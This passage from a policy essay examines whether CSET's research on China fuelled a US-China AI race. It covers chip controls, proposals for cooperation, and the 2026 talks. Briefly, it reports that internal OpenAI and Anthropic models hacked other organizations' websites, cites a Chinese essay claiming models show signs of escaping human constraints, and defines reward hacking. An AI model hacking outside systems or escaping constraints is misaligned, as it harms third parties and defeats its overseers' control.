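Toner told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that by 2015 at the latest, Chinese leaders assumed the United States would try to cut off their access to technology, and that American action against the telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei confirmed this for them. She therefore thought the controls on chipmaking equipment added little hostility, but she was less sure about the ban on advanced chips. Toner was defending her own center's work, and when she called China's first reaction mild, she did not account for its later restrictions on minerals. Still, CSET was founded in 2019, too late to have created the rivalry.

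There is good evidence that CSET gave officials better means of pursuing the rivalry, through Khan's research and the former staff who helped write the chip rules. Whether Washington would have been less hostile without them is a matter of judgment.

Officials have also used the same rivalry to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials cited it when they banned chip sales, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, which is a reason to sell more chips. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned in 2024 that it would let China take the lead. Toner told 80,000 Hours that "China bad" had been one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so they could support a policy that hurt China without saying what it was for. She therefore accepts part of the critics' case. If almost any proposal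 sounds better when linked to China, a center that publishes evidence about China can't control how lobbyists use that evidence.

### What CSET wrote about cooperation

CSET has also argued against treating AI as a race. Around the end of the center's first year, Imbrie and Kania wrote in a brief, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, that talk of an "AI arms race" could worsen tensions and was misleading, since machine learning is a set of techniques and not a weapon. They feared that armed forces would rush out untested systems to gain an advantage. To illustrate the stakes, they cited Poseidon, a self-navigating, nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia reportedly planned to field by 2027.

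A companion article, CSET's *Great powers must talk to each other about AI*, proposed a gradual approach:

1. American, Chinese and Russian experts agree on definitions of basic terms.
2. Unofficial groups discuss technical problems, such as "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing its task.
3. Governments develop shared methods of testing AI, and later bring them into talks between their armed forces.
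4. If this works, they exchange some safety techniques, even with rivals.

Sharing safety techniques with a rival has a precedent. During the Cold War, the United States developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, and offered to share them. But Imbrie and Kania acknowledged that safety techniques also make a weapon more reliable, so a rival that received them might deploy military AI sooner. They did not try to estimate how much China or Russia valued safety, which largely determines whether sharing is worth the risk.

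Several of CSET's other publications could calm an anxious official, such as Bresnick's review of Chinese military journals and the translated series on technologies that China had to import. But when Eric Schmidt and the retired general Jack Shanahan argued in 2025 that China was wisely concentrating on practical uses of AI instead of general intelligence, Hannas and Chang replied that China was pursuing both. Toner, however, told 80,000 Hours that she did not see Chinese leaders going after general intelligence the way the top American companies were. CSET corrects exaggeration in either direction, as a research center should, so its research won't always reassure officials.

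Even dissent at CSET tends to accept the rivalry. In December 2024 Jack Corrigan criticized Washington's enthusiasm for ever-larger AI models. He accepted that the United States should compete, but warned that this approach might leave it open to a technological surprise from competitors such as China. Davis praised the argument but dismissed it as a late hedge by the center.

CSET's proposals on cooperation also seem to have had less effect than its work on chips. In March 2021, Khan told senators that the United States should tighten controls and also look for ways to work with China to avoid a race to the bottom. The controls came the following year, but it is hard to find a comparable result from his advice on cooperation.

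### Toner on races and pacing

Toner objected to the idea of an AI race before she joined CSET. In November 2018 she, Zwetsloot and Jeffrey Ding published an essay in Foreign Affairs on the "dangers of zero-sum thinking" about China. She usually argues that a race has a finish line and AI does not, a point that CSET's *The case for slowing down AI* summarizes from a Vox article. She told 80,000 Hours that she was happy to say the United States and China were competing, but that "race" would be the right word only if one side could win for good by being slightly ahead at the end, for example by building the first AI that improves itself. She thought it unclear that this would happen, and risky to make decisions as if it would.

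She made a similar point to senators in April 2026, at a hearing titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". According to CSET, she told Josh Hawley that for now "the winner of any AI race" between the United States and China "is the AI". She said it was very important for American companies to stay ahead, but not at the cost of AI "overrunning the entire planet". By that autumn, interviewers were asking her about proposals to slow AI down. CSET lists a Bloomberg appearance in which she discussed the next steps for efforts to pace AI development.

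The strongest reply to the race objection is that officials listen to people who share their concerns, and the hearing is a good example. The committee had invited Toner to talk about Chinese theft, and she was able to warn it about losing control of AI. Andrew Lohn, another CSET researcher, used the rivalry to argue for rules on American companies. CSET reports that he told Congress to make any public support for AI developers conditional on their ability to protect the technology, so that "the benefits should not accrue to China". A consumer advocate might struggle to get that condition past members who dislike regulation. But these examples show only that Congress heard from CSET's researchers, not that it became more cautious.

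### Whether a lead buys caution

Supporters of the controls also argue that a country with a lead can slow down without falling behind. Kahl estimated in November 2025 that the best Chinese models were about six months behind and that the United States had at least five times as much high-end computing power as China. If American laboratories stopped for three months and Chinese ones kept going, a six-month lead would shrink to three.

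A pause might shrink the American lead by less than the length of the pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from. If a third of Chinese progress depends on copying, Chinese laboratories would make two months' worth of progress during a three-month American pause, and a six-month lead would shrink to four months. Theft, however, could shrink the lead further. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its best models, and a lead provides little extra time if China can steal the models behind it.

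A lead in AI helps safety only if the leading country uses it for that purpose, and critics can cite much in the American government's record. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that Trump began his term by canceling basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies, and that his later plan to remove barriers to innovation was titled "Winning the Race". Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that in September 2026 Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China. Johnson added that AI companies could regulate themselves. This is direct evidence that officials use the rivalry to resist safety measures, but many of them oppose regulation anyway, so it is harder to know whether they would have accepted such measures without the rivalry.

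Some companies have been more cautious than the objection predicts. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organizations' websites. According to the Center for American Progress, they paused training on their new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. The pauses were short, but they happened during the supposed race. Kahl also pointed out that in Silicon Valley "the race" mostly means the one between OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and their American rivals. These companies would have reasons to cut corners even if China had no AI industry, so CSET's writing on China can explain only part of the pressure to do so.

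### The talks of 2026

The Cairo Review essay predicted in 2025 that American policy would keep blocking an international system for AI safety. Relations between the two governments since then partly test that prediction.

The United States and China had held one official dialogue on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the Americans sent some of their best AI policy experts, while China sent people who specialized in dealing with Americans and knew almost nothing about AI. American diplomats also distrusted Chinese promises. In 2015 Xi had agreed to stop the theft of companies' trade secrets, and by most accounts it resumed within months. In autumn 2025 Toner told ChinaTalk that there was still no agreement about what problem a dialogue on superintelligence would address. The Chinese organizers of one discussion she attended couldn't agree among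 themselves whether to discuss only superintelligence or economic development too. None of these obstacles came from the way American think tanks described AI.

Talks resumed in 2026. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By September, worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After that meeting, in Washington, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said AI must stay "always under human control",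 according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

Chinese warnings about AI have become starker as well. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay saying that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Competition has not stopped the two governments from talking or Beijing from taking loss of control seriously, but they have not yet announced a limit on AI that either could verify.

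China's reaction to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown is better evidence that framing matters. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) compares it with the reaction to similar statements that Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 AI company employees made in June and July. Those statements received some coverage in China but no official reply. Amodei's September essay also called for tighter chip controls and warned about the Chinese Communist Party. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang found that official criticism focused overwhelmingly on how Amodei described China and touched only lightly on slowing down. Outside government, many Chinese experts were skeptical rather than hostile, and some influential ones were interested in a slowdown.

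The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay was also more prominent and more detailed than the earlier statements. But it suggests that a safety proposal can fail in Beijing because of the security argument added to persuade Washington. CSET's usual method has the same weakness, since the language that gets Toner invited to a Senate hearing may make her proposals less acceptable to the Chinese government, which would have to cooperate.

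Others think cooperation requires pressure. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on safety unless Washington combines narrow talks with the toughest possible export controls. McGuire belonged to the small White House group behind the original controls. A columnist in Townhall (2026) likewise wrote that the Geneva talks produced nothing because the United States lacked the leverage it has now. But the chip controls were already 19 months old when the Geneva talks took place. The 2026 talks don't settle the question either, because Washington relaxed its chip rules in January and tightened them in November.

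Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also wants to use the threat of trade restrictions, but his goal is a deal that binds both countries, because he thinks China will never accept one that keeps it permanently in second place. If he is right, the controls can help make AI safer only if the United States will give up some of its advantage in return for limits on both sides. The bargain Khan proposed at CSET was about chip subsidies, not safety.
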